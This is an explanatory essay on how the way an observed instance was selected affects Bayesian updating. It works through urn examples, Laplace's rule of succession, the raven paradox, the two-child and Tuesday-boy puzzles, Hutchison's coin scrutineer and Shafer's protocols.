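# Updating on a single observed instance when you do not know how it was selected

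## Why does it matter how an observed instance was selected?

People often judge how common something is in a population from one case, such as a crime in the news, a friend's account of an operation, or a customer's testimonial on a website. How far the case supports that judgment depends partly on how it, rather than another, came to their attention. Probability theory has a short rule for taking this into account, but it is often hard to apply. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and psychologists have all written about the difficulties.

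A stranger holds up a red ball from an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportions. The stranger may have drawn it blindly or searched the urn for a red one. If the draw was blind, the red ball is some evidence that the urn holds a good deal of red, because a blind draw from an urn with little red would usually have produced a white ball. A search would have found a red ball whether the urn held three or three thousand, so in that case the ball shows only that the urn held at least one.

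The *selection mechanism* is the process that determines which instances the observer sees. The blind draw is a *random draw*, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection. The hunt for a red ball is a *targeted search*, in which someone looks for an instance with a given feature and shows it to the observer if they find one.

The observer wants to know the *population frequency*, p, which is the share of a population that has some feature. For the urn, p is the share of red balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses the example of households in the United States in July 2020, where the feature is having a dog. A random draw of 400 households turns up 248 with dogs, or 62%. Someone who began with no preference among the possible values of p can then be about 96% sure that it lies between 0.57 and 0.67. This conclusion depends on the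 random draw, and would not follow if the 248 dog owners had been found among 400 households interviewed outside pet shops.

A larger sample does not solve the problem of unknown selection. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli worked on this sort of inference in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713). An article in the magazine Significance describes one of his cases, in which a person repeatedly draws from a vase of pebbles in the ratio 3 to 2, hoping to become certain of the ratio. Bernoulli proved that the observed ratio approaches the true one as the number of draws increases, but this holds only if the draws are blind. A stranger who puts the red ball back and looks for red again each time will show red a thousand times in a row, whether the urn is 1% red or 99% red.

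### Bayes' rule

We need three terms to describe how much a red ball shows. A *prior* is a degree of belief in a hypothesis before taking an observation into account, and a *posterior* is the degree of belief afterwards. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true.

"Likelihood" is a bad name for the probability of the observation given the hypothesis, since in ordinary English it sounds like the probability of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the word unfortunate but by now unavoidable, and gives an example in which the two probabilities are far apart. An American alive on 1 January 2000 is picked at random. The hypothesis is that this person died during the year, and the observation is that the person was 75 or older. People of that age made up 57% of the year's deaths, so the likelihood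 is 0.57. Only about 8% of people of that age died that year, so the posterior probability of the hypothesis is about 0.08.

Bayes' rule connects the two. The probability that a hypothesis is true *and* the observation occurs is the prior times the likelihood. Dividing this product by the overall probability of the observation gives the posterior. That overall probability is usually the hardest part to work out, because it requires an average over every hypothesis anyone might hold. Fortunately it is the same for all of them, so it cancels when one posterior is divided by another. For two rival hypotheses H1 and H2 and an observation E, with the upright bar read as "given", what remains is:

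P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The posterior odds equal the *likelihood ratio* times the prior odds. Odds are one probability divided by another. A racehorse with 7 to 5 odds of winning has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing.

The observation enters this formula only through the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 to 1 multiplies the odds by ten. If the ratio is 1 to 1, the observation was equally probable under both hypotheses and the odds don't change, however vivid or surprising the observation was.

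### Two urns

Suppose the observer knows that the stranger's urn is one of two kinds. In one kind, 10% of the balls are red, and in the other, 50% are. A fair coin flip determined which kind the stranger got, so the prior odds are 1 to 1.

If the stranger drew blind, the probability of a red ball was 0.5 from the half-red urn and 0.1 from the other, a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1. Since the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are also 5 to 1, and the probability of the half-red urn rises from 50% to 5/6, or about 83%. If the stranger searched for a red ball and was sure to find one in either urn, both likelihoods are 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

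Counting cases gives the same answer without the formula. Imagine 200 strangers, 100 with a half-red urn and 100 with the other kind. If they all draw blind, about 50 red balls come out of the half-red urns and 10 out of the others, so 50 of the 60 strangers holding a red ball have a half-red urn. If they all search their urns for a red ball, all 200 find one, and 100 of them have a half-red urn, which is the proportion the observer started with.

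The blind draw could also have produced a white ball. A white ball has probability 0.5 from the half-red urn and 0.9 from the 10% urn, so it would have favoured the 10% urn by 9 to 5. A red ball from a blind draw is evidence for the half-red urn because a white one would have been evidence against it. The stranger who searched for a red ball would have shown one whichever urn it was, so that red ball favours neither urn.

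The posterior also depends on the prior. For example, if only one urn in ten is half red, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The blind draw still multiplies them by five, but that only raises them to 5 to 9.

| How the stranger came by the red ball | Likelihood, 50% urn | Likelihood, 10% urn | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for the 50% urn, from a prior of 50% | Posterior for the 50% urn, from a prior of 10% |
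|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind draw | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 36% |
| Search sure to succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10% |

The same is true of much stronger evidence than a red ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic describes a home Covid-19 test that is positive for 94% of symptomatic people who have the disease and 2% of those who do not. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 47 to 1. It raises a prior probability of infection of 1% to 32%, and a prior of 10% to 84%.

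Some critics think that comparing likelihoods is not enough for an account of evidence. They object to the "law of likelihood", associated with the statistician Richard Royall, which holds that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the likelihood ratio measures by how much. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post, questions the use of such a comparison, since it does not amount to evidence for or against either hypothesis by itself. Royall accepted that limitation and held that only comparisons make sense.

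The worry is fair, as a third urn shows. If 90% of its balls are red and all three urns start out equally probable, a red ball from a blind draw favours the half-red urn over the 10% urn by 5 to 1, and the 90% urn over the half-red one by 9 to 5. The probability of the half-red urn stays at one third, while that of the 90% urn rises to 60% and that of the 10% urn falls to about 7%. So "5 to 1 in favour" is true, but it would badly mislead anyone who had forgotten the 90% urn. Bayesians handle this by putting priors on the full list of hypotheses, which doesn't help someone who distrusts priors. But this dispute makes little difference to the question of selection. If a search for a red ball would succeed in every urn on the list, its success has a likelihood of 1 for each urn and so favours none of them, whatever the priors.

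### The mechanism belongs in the likelihood

The two rows of the table describe the same ball and the same urns but make different assumptions about how the stranger got the ball. Every likelihood contains some such assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic makes this explicit by writing the likelihood as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis *and* the conditions of observation, on the grounds that results alone can seldom, if ever, settle how they bear on a hypothesis. For the urn, "the probability of red if p is 0.1" is incomplete without saying how the ball was selected. The probability is 0.1 for a blind draw, 1 for a thorough search for a red ball, and somewhere in between for a search that stops after a few balls.

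The conditions of observation might also affect the prior. Usually they do not. Knowing that a stranger is about to draw blind, for example, gives you no information about what is in the urn. But according to the entry, this has to be checked. A stranger who sets out to search for red may already know something about the contents.

The way an observation was selected can reverse which hypothesis it supports. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a coin that is equally likely to land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a later essay on selective reporting, compares two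 answers. The probability is 0.89 if the speaker chose those three flips regardless of how they landed, and 0.06 if the speaker mentioned every flip that came up heads and none that came up tails.

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker chose the three flips before seeing how they landed, the three heads raise the odds from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the speaker's rule was to name every head and stay silent about tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Three doublings and seven halvings then bring the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06. The same true announcement should therefore make a listener fairly confident that the coin favours heads under the first rule, but nearly sure that it does not under the second. A listener who assumes the wrong rule will be badly misled.

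The statistician Glenn Shafer holds in *Comment* (2021) that Bayesian updating on a piece of news is legitimate only if a protocol had already identified that news as something the observer might learn. By "protocol" he means a specification of what an observer may come to learn at each step. Being told something can carry more information than the bare fact, as *Updating Probabilities* also points out, and without a protocol we cannot say how much more. Shafer adds that people often cannot supply one. That seems right about most of what people hear in a day, and it is a reason to be cautious about the resulting probabilities. Whether it is a reason not to update in such cases is more contentious.

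### Existence, frequency and method

A red ball can be evidence about whether the urn contains any red balls, what share of its balls are red, and how the stranger picked this one. People easily confuse these questions, and a ball that settles one of them can be no help in answering another.

A single red ball proves that the urn contained at least one, whether the stranger drew it blind or searched for it, provided that it really came from the urn. The probability of drawing a red ball from an urn without any is zero, so the hypothesis that the urn had none ends up with a posterior of zero, however probable it seemed beforehand. Searching is the better way to find out whether an urn contains any red balls. If one ball in a thousand is red, a blind draw will almost certainly miss it, while a patient search will find it. A patient search that finds no red ball is therefore good evidence that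 the urn has none.

What you can infer about the share of red balls does depend on how the ball was selected. Any red ball refutes the claim that the urn holds none. But the claim that the urn holds only a few becomes somewhat less likely if the ball was drawn without looking, and not if someone searched for a red one.

An observed instance can also be evidence about how it was selected. Suppose the observer knows that 10% of the balls in the urn are red and wonders how the stranger got the red one. A thorough search for a red ball was certain to produce one, while a blind draw had a one in ten chance, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the search. If half the balls were red, it would be only 2 to 1. The rarer the observed thing is, the more strongly observing it suggests that someone looked for it. An observer who knows neither the share of red balls nor the stranger's method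 has to use a single ball as evidence about both at once.

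## What does one ball show when you know how it was chosen?

In the earlier example with two urns, the share of red balls, p, had only two possible values. Usually it could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the urn is very large and the observer starts out thinking every share is equally probable. Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*. Its graph is a flat line at height 1 from p = 0 to p = 1, and the area under the line between any two values of p is the probability that the true share lies between them.

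### A blind draw

A stranger draws blind and gets a red ball. If the share of red balls is p, the probability of this was p. Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the flat prior at each value of p by this likelihood. The result is a straight line that rises from 0 at p = 0, where a red ball was impossible, to 1 at p = 1, where it was certain. The area under this line is a triangle with base 1 and height 1, so it is 1/2. The area under a probability density must be 1, so we double every height and get a posterior density of 2p.

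The probability that most of the balls are red is the area to the right of p = 1/2. The part to the left is a small triangle, half as wide and half as high as the whole. It has a quarter of the area, which leaves 3/4 for a red majority. The mean of p, which is also the probability that the next blind draw gives red, is the average of p weighted by the new density:

∫ p × 2p dp = 2/3, with p running from 0 to 1

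One ball therefore raises the expected share from a half to two thirds, but the observer can still be 90% sure only that the share lies between 22% and 97%.

In January 2024 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked users of X to imagine an urn of 100 balls, some red and some green. Someone had set the number of red balls by picking a number between 0 and 100 from a hat. You draw a ball and it is red. Is a second ball more likely to be red or green, or are the two equally likely? According to Quanta Magazine's *Perplexing the Web, One Probability Puzzle at a Time* (2024), about 22% of the tens of thousands who voted chose red, the right answer. One respondent compared the draw to fishing, where a quick catch means there are probably a lot of fish in the lake.

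Another respondent, George Lowther, found a proof that needs almost no calculation. You line up 101 balls, pick one at random, paint every ball to its left green and every ball to its right red, and throw the picked ball away. This leaves 100 balls, with every number of reds from 0 to 100 equally probable. If you then draw a ball at random and it is red, it lay to the right of the discarded one. By symmetry, a second drawn ball is equally likely to have been to the left of both, between them, or to the right of both. It is red in the last two cases, so the probability that it is red is 2/3.

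Paterson and Stinson (2026), in *Daniel Litt's probability puzzle*, prove that the answer is 2/3 for any urn with at least two balls. They also show that if someone deliberately takes out a red ball instead of drawing blind, the next ball is red with probability 1/2. The deliberate removal rules out only the urn with no red balls. The remaining hundred urns hold an average of 50.5 red balls, and taking one away leaves an average of 49.5 out of 99.

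How a marble was chosen can determine whether betting on its colour makes money. *The Urn of Mystery* (2018), a blog post about an example from the writer Douglas Hubbard, describes a bet on a warehouse full of urns of red and green marbles. A gambler names the majority colour in each urn, wins $10 if right and pays $20 if wrong. Guessing loses $5 an urn on average. A gambler who draws one marble at random and bets on its colour is right three times in four, and so earns an average of $2.50 an urn. But if a helper searched each urn for a green marble and handed that over, the gambler would again lose $5 an urn on average.

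### The rule of succession

Longer runs of blind draws work the same way. If m draws have all been red, the likelihood is p multiplied by itself m times, or p^m. The posterior density is (m + 1)p^m, and its mean is

(m + 1) / (m + 2)

This is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace stated in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. It gives 2/3 after one red ball, 3/4 after two, and 11/12 after ten. If only r of the m balls were red, the mean is (r + 1)/(m + 2). An easy way to remember the rule is to add one imaginary red ball and one imaginary white ball to the record and take the proportion of red balls.

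Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. Counting 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics have mocked him for this ever since, but he added in the next sentence that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who knows what makes the sun rise. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, interprets the calculation as measuring what repetition alone can teach someone who knows nothing else, which seems fair.

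Richard Price, a minister and friend of Thomas Bayes, had earlier considered an event that has happened once and about which nothing else is known. In his appendix to the essay by Bayes that he presented in 1763, he put the odds at 3 to 1 that the event's chance of happening on any one trial is more than a half. These odds are equivalent to the probability of 3/4 found above for a red majority. Laplace's odds after one success are 2 to 1 because they are the odds that the next ball is red, not that most of the balls are.

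Price was also careful about which observation to count. He imagined throwing a solid with an unknown and perhaps endless number of sides. Some side has to come up on the first throw, and nobody could have named it in advance, so the throw shows only that the solid has such a side. The thrower still has no idea how common that side is, so the uniform prior applies from this point. The odds become 3 to 1 only if the second throw shows the same side. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, sees this as an early answer to the modern problem of testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it.

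The economist William Stanley Jevons was less careful when he wrote in 1877 that someone who sees a shark for the first time, accompanied by a pilot fish, should give odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. The logician John Venn asked what would count as a repetition, and whether the pilot fish had to swim in front, at the same distance, or in the same ocean. I doubt that any formula answers this. The 2 to 1 odds apply to someone who was already wondering about pilot fish and thought every frequency equally probable. Someone who notices a striking detail and only then asks how common it is has chosen the question to fit what they saw.

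### Showing one ball out of several

Many cases fall between a blind draw and a search of the whole urn, with the stranger looking at a few balls and showing one. Suppose the stranger draws n balls blind, looks at them all and holds up a red one. What this shows about the urn depends on when the stranger would have held up a white one instead.

Some strangers prefer red, and show a red ball whenever they have one. They fail only if all n balls are white, which has probability (1 − p)^n, so the likelihood of seeing red is

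1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten balls drawn, the chance that at least one is red is 0.65 if a tenth of the urn is red, 0.97 if three tenths are, and 0.999 if half are, and it barely changes after that. The red ball is therefore evidence against very small shares of red but hardly helps distinguish among the rest.

The mean follows from the rule of succession. Before the search, the probability that the first ball is white is 1/2. If it is, the probability that the second is white too is 2/3, then 3/4 for the third, and so on. Multiplying these together gives 1/(n + 1) as the probability that all n are white. In that case the expected share of red drops to 1/(n + 2). Otherwise the search succeeds, with probability n/(n + 1), and the expected share becomes some number M. The two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the 1/2 that the observer started with:

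[n/(n + 1)] × M + [1/(n + 1)] × [1/(n + 2)] = 1/2

Solving for M gives

M = (n + 3) / (2(n + 2))

With n = 1 this is 2/3, as it should be, since a stranger with one ball has no choice about what to show. With n = 10 it is 13/24, or about 0.54. Finding no red among ten balls would have been much more informative, and would have lowered the expected share from 1/2 to 1/12.

Other strangers prefer white and show red only when all n balls are red, so an observer who sees a red ball learns that all n are red. The likelihood is then p^n, the same as for n blind draws that all come up red, and the posterior mean is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For n = 10, that is 11/12, or about 0.92.

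| Balls the stranger looked at | Prefers red: expected share of red | Prefers red: probability of a red majority | Prefers white: expected share of red | Prefers white: probability of a red majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 55.0% | 91.7% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |

Inspecting all ten balls before choosing one matters only if their colours affect the choice. If a stranger inspects all ten, shuffles them and then picks one with eyes shut, the draw is still blind and the mean is again 2/3. If the colours do affect the choice, an observer who does not know the stranger's preference cannot tell which half of the table to use. With ten balls, the mean could be either 54% or 92%, depending on that preference.

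### Other priors

All these figures assume a uniform prior, which is convenient but often unreasonable. For example, a uniform prior implies that the share of people struck by lightning is as likely to be above a half as below it, which hardly anyone believes.

Marchand, in *On an intriguing urn probability problem*, gives a formula that works for any prior. If the first ball goes back into the urn, or the urn is so large that its removal makes no difference, the probability of a second red after a first is the probability of two reds divided by the probability of one:

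E(p²) / E(p)

Here E is the average over the prior. The result is higher than the prior mean by the variance of p divided by that mean. Variance measures how spread out the prior is, so for a given mean, seeing a red ball raises the estimate more if you were less sure of the share. If you already knew the share, the estimate doesn't change.

The formula is especially simple for *beta* priors, a family with two adjustable numbers, a and b. A red ball moves the mean from a/(a + b) to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. Someone with much more experience of half-red urns might set both numbers to 50, and one red ball would then move their mean only from 50% to 50.5%.

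Now let a be 1 and b be 99, which suits something thought to be rare. The expected share starts at 1%, and a red ball from a blind draw almost doubles it, to 1.98%. If the stranger prefers red and looks through ten balls, a red one raises the expected share to 1.90%, which is nearly as much. That may seem odd, since under the uniform prior the same search was so much weaker than a blind draw. But when red is this rare, ten balls usually include none. Doubling the share of red then nearly doubles the chance that the search succeeds, just as it doubles the chance that a blind draw does. If the search covers a thousand balls, success is likely anyway and the expected share rises only to 1.09%. *A search weakens the evidence to the extent that it would have succeeded whatever the urn was like.*

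A uniform prior over shares is also quite different from tossing a coin for the colour of each ball. *The improbable outcome*, a short note on confusing the two, describes a bag of three balls, each coloured by a coin toss. One of them turns out to be red. Each of the other two is still as likely to be red as not, because the tosses were independent. Betting that both are red because a bag of three reds was certain to produce a red ball is therefore a mistake. A large urn filled by coin tosses is almost certainly close to half red, and one ball does not change that.

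In a warehouse of such urns, a gambler who drew a marble before making Hubbard's bet would be right only slightly more than half the time, and would still lose nearly $5 an urn on average. *How to Measure Anything* states the rule with the condition that all proportions are equally likely, but *The Urn of Mystery* leaves that condition out.

Another of Litt's puzzles shows how much one ball can change a probability. There are 100 urns of 99 balls each. One urn holds only red balls, and each of the other 99 holds a single red ball and 98 green ones. You pick an urn at random, draw a ball blind and get red. The all-red urn holds 99 of the 198 red balls, so its probability rises from 1% to 50%. The next ball from the same urn is therefore equally likely to be red or green, which 32.3% of voters got right, according to the poll figures in *Urn puzzle in Racket.Gamble*. If you had instead searched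 the urn for a red ball, you would have found one whichever urn you had picked, so the probability of the all-red urn would have stayed at 1%.

Suppose an observer seriously doubts that there are any red balls, assigning a probability of 1/2 to there being none and spreading the rest evenly over the possible shares. The expected share of red is then 25%. A stranger who prefers red looks through ten balls and holds up a red one. This rules out the hypothesis of no red balls and raises the expected share to 54%, so even a targeted search can change beliefs a lot when existence is in doubt. A second successful search, through ten fresh balls, raises the expected share only to 56%, because the observer already knows that red balls exist. If the first search had failed, the probability of no red balls would have risen from 1/2 to 11/12.

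The existence of one instance can also be evidence that there are many. Price remarked that if we have often found things of one sort lying together, finding one of them in a new place is a reason to expect many more there. In the extreme case, where a factory fills each urn with balls of a single colour, one red ball proves that the whole urn is red, whether the stranger drew it blind or searched for a red one.

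General claims need a prior of this uneven kind for evidence to make them probable. Under the uniform prior, the claim that all the balls in an urn of 100 are red starts with a probability of only 1/101. One blind red draw raises it to 2/101, and ten raise it to only 11/101. The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed this out in 1918, and as Zabell recounts, many thought it seriously weakened the hope of justifying induction by probability. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch replied a year later that the problem lay in the prior, and that "all red" and "none red" should each get some probability of their own.

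For example, suppose the urn is very large this time, and you give "all red" a prior probability of 1/2 and spread the rest uniformly over the possible shares of red balls. One red ball drawn blind raises the probability of "all red" to 2/3, and ten raise it to 11/12. If a stranger who prefers red looks through ten balls and shows you a red one, the probability rises only to 52%.

### Black ravens

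"All ravens are black" is a general claim of this sort, and every black raven seems to support it at least a little. In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out the awkward consequence that a red apple should support it too. The claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a red apple is a non-black non-raven.

Allen Downey argues in *The Raven Paradox* that the puzzle arises because the word "observe" leaves unclear how the observer came by the apple. He imagines a small world of nine ravens and 19 other things. Any number of each may be black, and every combination of the two numbers is equally probable, so the probability that all ravens are black starts at 10%. If you pick a thing at random and it is a red apple, the probability stays at 10%. But if you pick at random from the *non-black* things and get an apple, it rises to about 15%, because you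 might have picked a non-black raven and did not. With 1,000 other things instead of 19, it rises only to 10.2%. Royall had made the same distinction using the example of a red pencil.

In this small world, seeing a black raven raises the probability of the rule to 20%, whether you picked it from all things or only from ravens. Downey concludes that no prior would make a black raven count against the rule. That is correct if the world is known to contain nine ravens, but not if the number of ravens is also uncertain.

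In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good compared two possible worlds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. The rule that all ravens are black is true only in the first.

You pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. The probability of this was 100 in 1,000,100 in the first world and 1,000 in 1,001,001 in the second. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 10 to 1 in favour of the second world, where not all ravens are black. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50% to 9%.

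Suppose instead that you pick at random from the ravens alone, and the one you get is black. This was certain in the first world and had a probability of 1,000 in 1,001 in the second, so it favours the first by 1.001 to 1. The probability of the rule rises from 50% to 50.02%. You would need about 2,300 such ravens in a row, returning each one before the next pick, to favour the first world by 10 to 1.

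The random bird might not have been a raven, so getting a raven is evidence that ravens are common, which in this example is true only if the rule is false. The random raven was certain to be a raven, so only its colour is informative.

Good chose the numbers to get this result, putting ten times as many black ravens in the world with the exception. His example still refutes the principle that an instance of a rule always supports it, because a single possible case is enough. The arrangement is also not very strange, since a larger population is more likely to include an exception.

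A search for a black raven would succeed in both worlds, so its success favours neither. A thorough search for a white raven would show which world this is, whether or not it found one.

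## Should you update on the fact or on how you came to learn it?

People who report a fact seldom explain how they learned it. Applying Bayes' rule to the fact alone can give the wrong answer, as a well-known puzzle about a family with two children shows.

Mr Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Assume that each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, whatever the sex of the other. Then the four possibilities, in order of birth, are boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl, each with probability 1/4. Having at least one boy rules out girl-girl. Boy-boy is one of the three cases left, so the answer seems to be 1/3.

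Martin Gardner published the puzzle with this solution in his Scientific American column in 1959. He paired it with a question about Mr Jones, whose older child is a girl. The probability that Jones has two girls is 1/2, because only the younger child's sex is unknown. Many people also answer 1/2 for Smith, and textbooks correct them. But Gardner later decided that his solution was wrong, because the puzzle omits how anyone learned about the boy. Khovanova (2011), in *Martin Gardner's Mistake*, regrets that the solution is still much better known than the correction. Scientific American's *Math Puzzle*, for example, gives the answer as 1/3.

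### Three ways to hear about a boy

Suppose that of 400 two-child families, 100 have two boys, 200 have a boy and a girl, and 100 have two girls. An honest informant visits them all and tells you the sex of one child in each.

Suppose the informant mentions a boy whenever there is one. You hear about a boy in 300 families, and 100 of these have two boys, so the probability of two boys is 1/3. If the informant instead picks a child at random, you hear about a boy in all 100 two-boy families and half of the 200 mixed ones, so the probability is 1/2. If the informant mentions a boy only when there is no girl, you hear about a boy only in the 100 two-boy families, so the probability is 1.

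Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023) describe everyday versions of the first two cases in *Variations on the two-child problem*. At a school meeting, the principal asks parents who have boys to go to another room, and Mr Smith, who has two children, gets up. Every parent of a boy would have got up, so the probability that both his children are boys is 1/3. If you instead meet him in the street with a child he introduces as his son, the probability is 1/2, provided that he was equally likely to take either child for a walk. If he never takes girls on walks, it is 1/3 again.

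The answer of 1/3 cannot be right for every informant. If it were, by symmetry a report of a girl would make the probability of two girls 1/3. The informant has to mention one sex or the other, so you would know in advance that the probability of two children of the same sex would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, whatever you heard. If you are sure that the next piece of news will lower a probability, you should already have lowered it. This contradiction does not arise with an informant who mentions a boy whenever possible, because that informant mentions a girl only when both children are girls. The probability that the children have the same sex then falls to 1/3 for three quarters of families and rises to 1 for the rest, which averages to 1/2.

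Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, concluded that a model of this kind of problem has to represent both the outcome and the procedure that revealed it. Small changes in wording can suggest a different procedure, and Bar-Hillel (2010), in *A Commentary on Mel Rutherford's 'On the Use and Misuse'*, agreed with a critic that such changes can therefore change the correct answer.

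A variant that went viral in 2010 adds an apparently pointless detail. A man called Foshee says that he has two children, and that one is a boy born on a Tuesday. In the popular solution, each child has 14 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday. Of the 27 ways for a pair of children to include at least one Tuesday boy, 13 have two boys, so the probability that both children are boys is 13/27, or about 48%. This is much higher than 1/3, the answer without the weekday, because families with two boys are almost twice as likely to include a Tuesday boy as families with one.

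That is correct if someone asked Foshee whether he had a boy born on a Tuesday. If he picked one of his children at random and described that child, the probability is 1/2. If he describes a boy whenever he has one, choosing at random between two, it is 1/3, because the boy he describes is equally likely to have been born on a Tuesday whether or not that boy has a brother. As the blog post *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* points out, the evidence is that Foshee *says* this, so you need a model of what else he might have said.

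Börgers and Nour Eddine get similar results with a boy's name in place of the weekday. If one boy in 50 is called Adam, about 49.7% of the two-child families that have an Adam have two boys. But suppose the government orders every family with a boy to send one to register for military service, and Mr Smith turns up with a son called Adam. If families with two boys toss a coin to decide which to send, the probability that Smith has two boys is about 33%.

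### Hutchison's coins

Hutchison (1999), in *What are conditional probabilities conditional upon?*, turned this kind of example into a general criticism of how textbooks state Bayesian updating. In the usual statement, someone who learns Y should change the probability of X to

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

Here Y is a fact, such as that the family has at least one boy. Hutchison replaces it with Y*, the event that the observer finds out that Y is true:

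P(X | Y*) = P(X and Y*) / P(Y*)

The probability that a two-child family has a boy is 3/4, but if the informant picks a child at random, the probability that you hear about a boy is only 1/2. A family with two boys always produces such a report, so the probability that a family has two boys and you hear about a boy is 1/4. Dividing 1/4 by 1/2 gives a 1/2 probability of two boys, which is the right answer for this informant. If you update only on the fact that the family has a boy, you divide by 3/4 instead and get 1/3.

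Hutchison separates the fact from the report more clearly with an urn of eight coins. Two have heads on both sides, two have tails on both sides, and four have one of each. A scrutineer draws a coin at random, takes it behind a screen, and brings it back lying flat on a saucer, so that only one face is visible. The observer, who knows the scrutineer's rule for choosing which face to show, sees a head and must work out the probability that the hidden face is also a head.

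The urn contains twice as many mixed coins as two-headed ones, so the odds in favour of a two-headed coin start at 1 to 2. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio for the scrutineer's rule gives Hutchison's results, shown in the last column.

| The scrutineer's rule | Probability of showing a head if the coin has two | Probability of showing a head if the coin has one | Probability of two heads after the observer sees one |
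|---|---|---|---|
| Show a head only if there is no tail to show | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Toss the coin and show the upper face | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Show a head whenever there is one | 1 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Ignore half of all draws; otherwise show a head for every mixed coin but only half of the two-headed ones | 1/4 | 1/2 | 20% |
| Show a head only if the coin also has a tail | 0 | 1 | 0% |

So the same true observation, "this coin has at least one head", is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. The 50% figure also assumes fair coins. If the coins tend to land one way up, the answer changes, even though this bias did not affect which coin was drawn from the urn.

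The textbook answer of 1/3 is correct when the scrutineer shows a head whenever there is one. Hutchison calls such a procedure *persistent*, meaning that it always reveals the fact if the fact is true. The procedure must also be *reliable*, meaning that it never indicates the fact when the fact is false. A medical test like this would have no false negatives and no false positives. The report then occurs exactly when the fact is true, so updating on either one gives the same answer.

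The formula works under a weaker condition than persistence. If a scrutineer ignores half of all draws but otherwise shows a head whenever there is one, both likelihoods halve and their ratio stays at 1 to 1. The answer is still 1/3 because the report is equally probable for every coin that it leaves possible, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Everyday sources often fail to meet this condition because people are more likely to mention some facts than others, often for reasons connected with what you want to know.

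Even an irrelevant report can be informative if you know why someone made it. Suppose half the coins of each kind are bronze and half are nickel. Normally, you would learn nothing about a coin's faces from hearing that it is bronze. But if the scrutineer says "bronze" only when the coin is bronze *and* has two heads, you can conclude from the report that it has two heads. A false statement can be just as informative. In another of Hutchison's examples, the scrutineer announces that 2 plus 2 is 5 whenever the coin has two heads, and an observer who knows this habit learns from the announcement that the coin on the saucer has two heads.

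### A bet that the naive updater loses

Someone who always updates on the bare fact can lose money to a scrutineer who never lies. Hutchison's example applies the 20% rule from the table to families. You know only that a green light comes on for some of the families with at least one boy, and never for a family without one. Each time you see the green light you pay $1, and you get $4 if the family has two boys.

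If you think the probability of two boys is 1/3, a prize of $3 would be fair, so $4 looks generous. You expect to gain 33 cents per bet.

Of 16 typical families, four have two boys, eight have one and four have none. The scrutineer tosses a coin for each family and inspects the family only if the coin lands heads, which leaves about two families with two boys, four with one and two with none. The green light comes on for all four families with one boy. For a family with two boys, the scrutineer tosses again and turns the light on only if the coin lands heads again, so it comes on for one of the two. The light therefore comes on for five families, one of which has two boys, so you pay $5 and get back $4.

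The light was accurate every time, and your losses would be your only reason to suspect anything. Hutchison advises refusing the bet unless the scrutineer explains how the light works.

### Shafer's protocol

Shafer argued in 1985 that updating requires a protocol for what the observer may learn. In his memoir *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, he traces the idea to a 1972 seminar on Bayes's essay, where he became dissatisfied with Bayes's argument for updating.

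The argument uses a conditional bet. Suppose you bet that a family with two children has two boys, and you get your stake back if it has none. For a prize of $1, a fair stake is P(X and Y) / P(Y) dollars, or about 33 cents, where X is "two boys" and Y is "at least one boy". Bayes reasoned that if you later learn that there is a boy, the bet is on and the price is still fair, so your new probability of two boys is 1/3.

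Shafer objects that this assumes the way you learned it has no connection with whether you will win. Suppose you can buy the bet for 33 cents only after an informant picks a child at random and tells you that it is a boy. You will then win half the time and gain an average of 17 cents a bet. The price was fair across all families with at least one boy, but families with two boys make up a larger share of those you hear about.

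This difficulty doesn't arise if you watch the events as they happen. If the older child is a boy and you are waiting for the younger to be born, nobody disputes that the probability of two boys is 1/2. Shafer therefore wants to build the order of learning into the probability model, as a tree that branches wherever you could learn one of several things.

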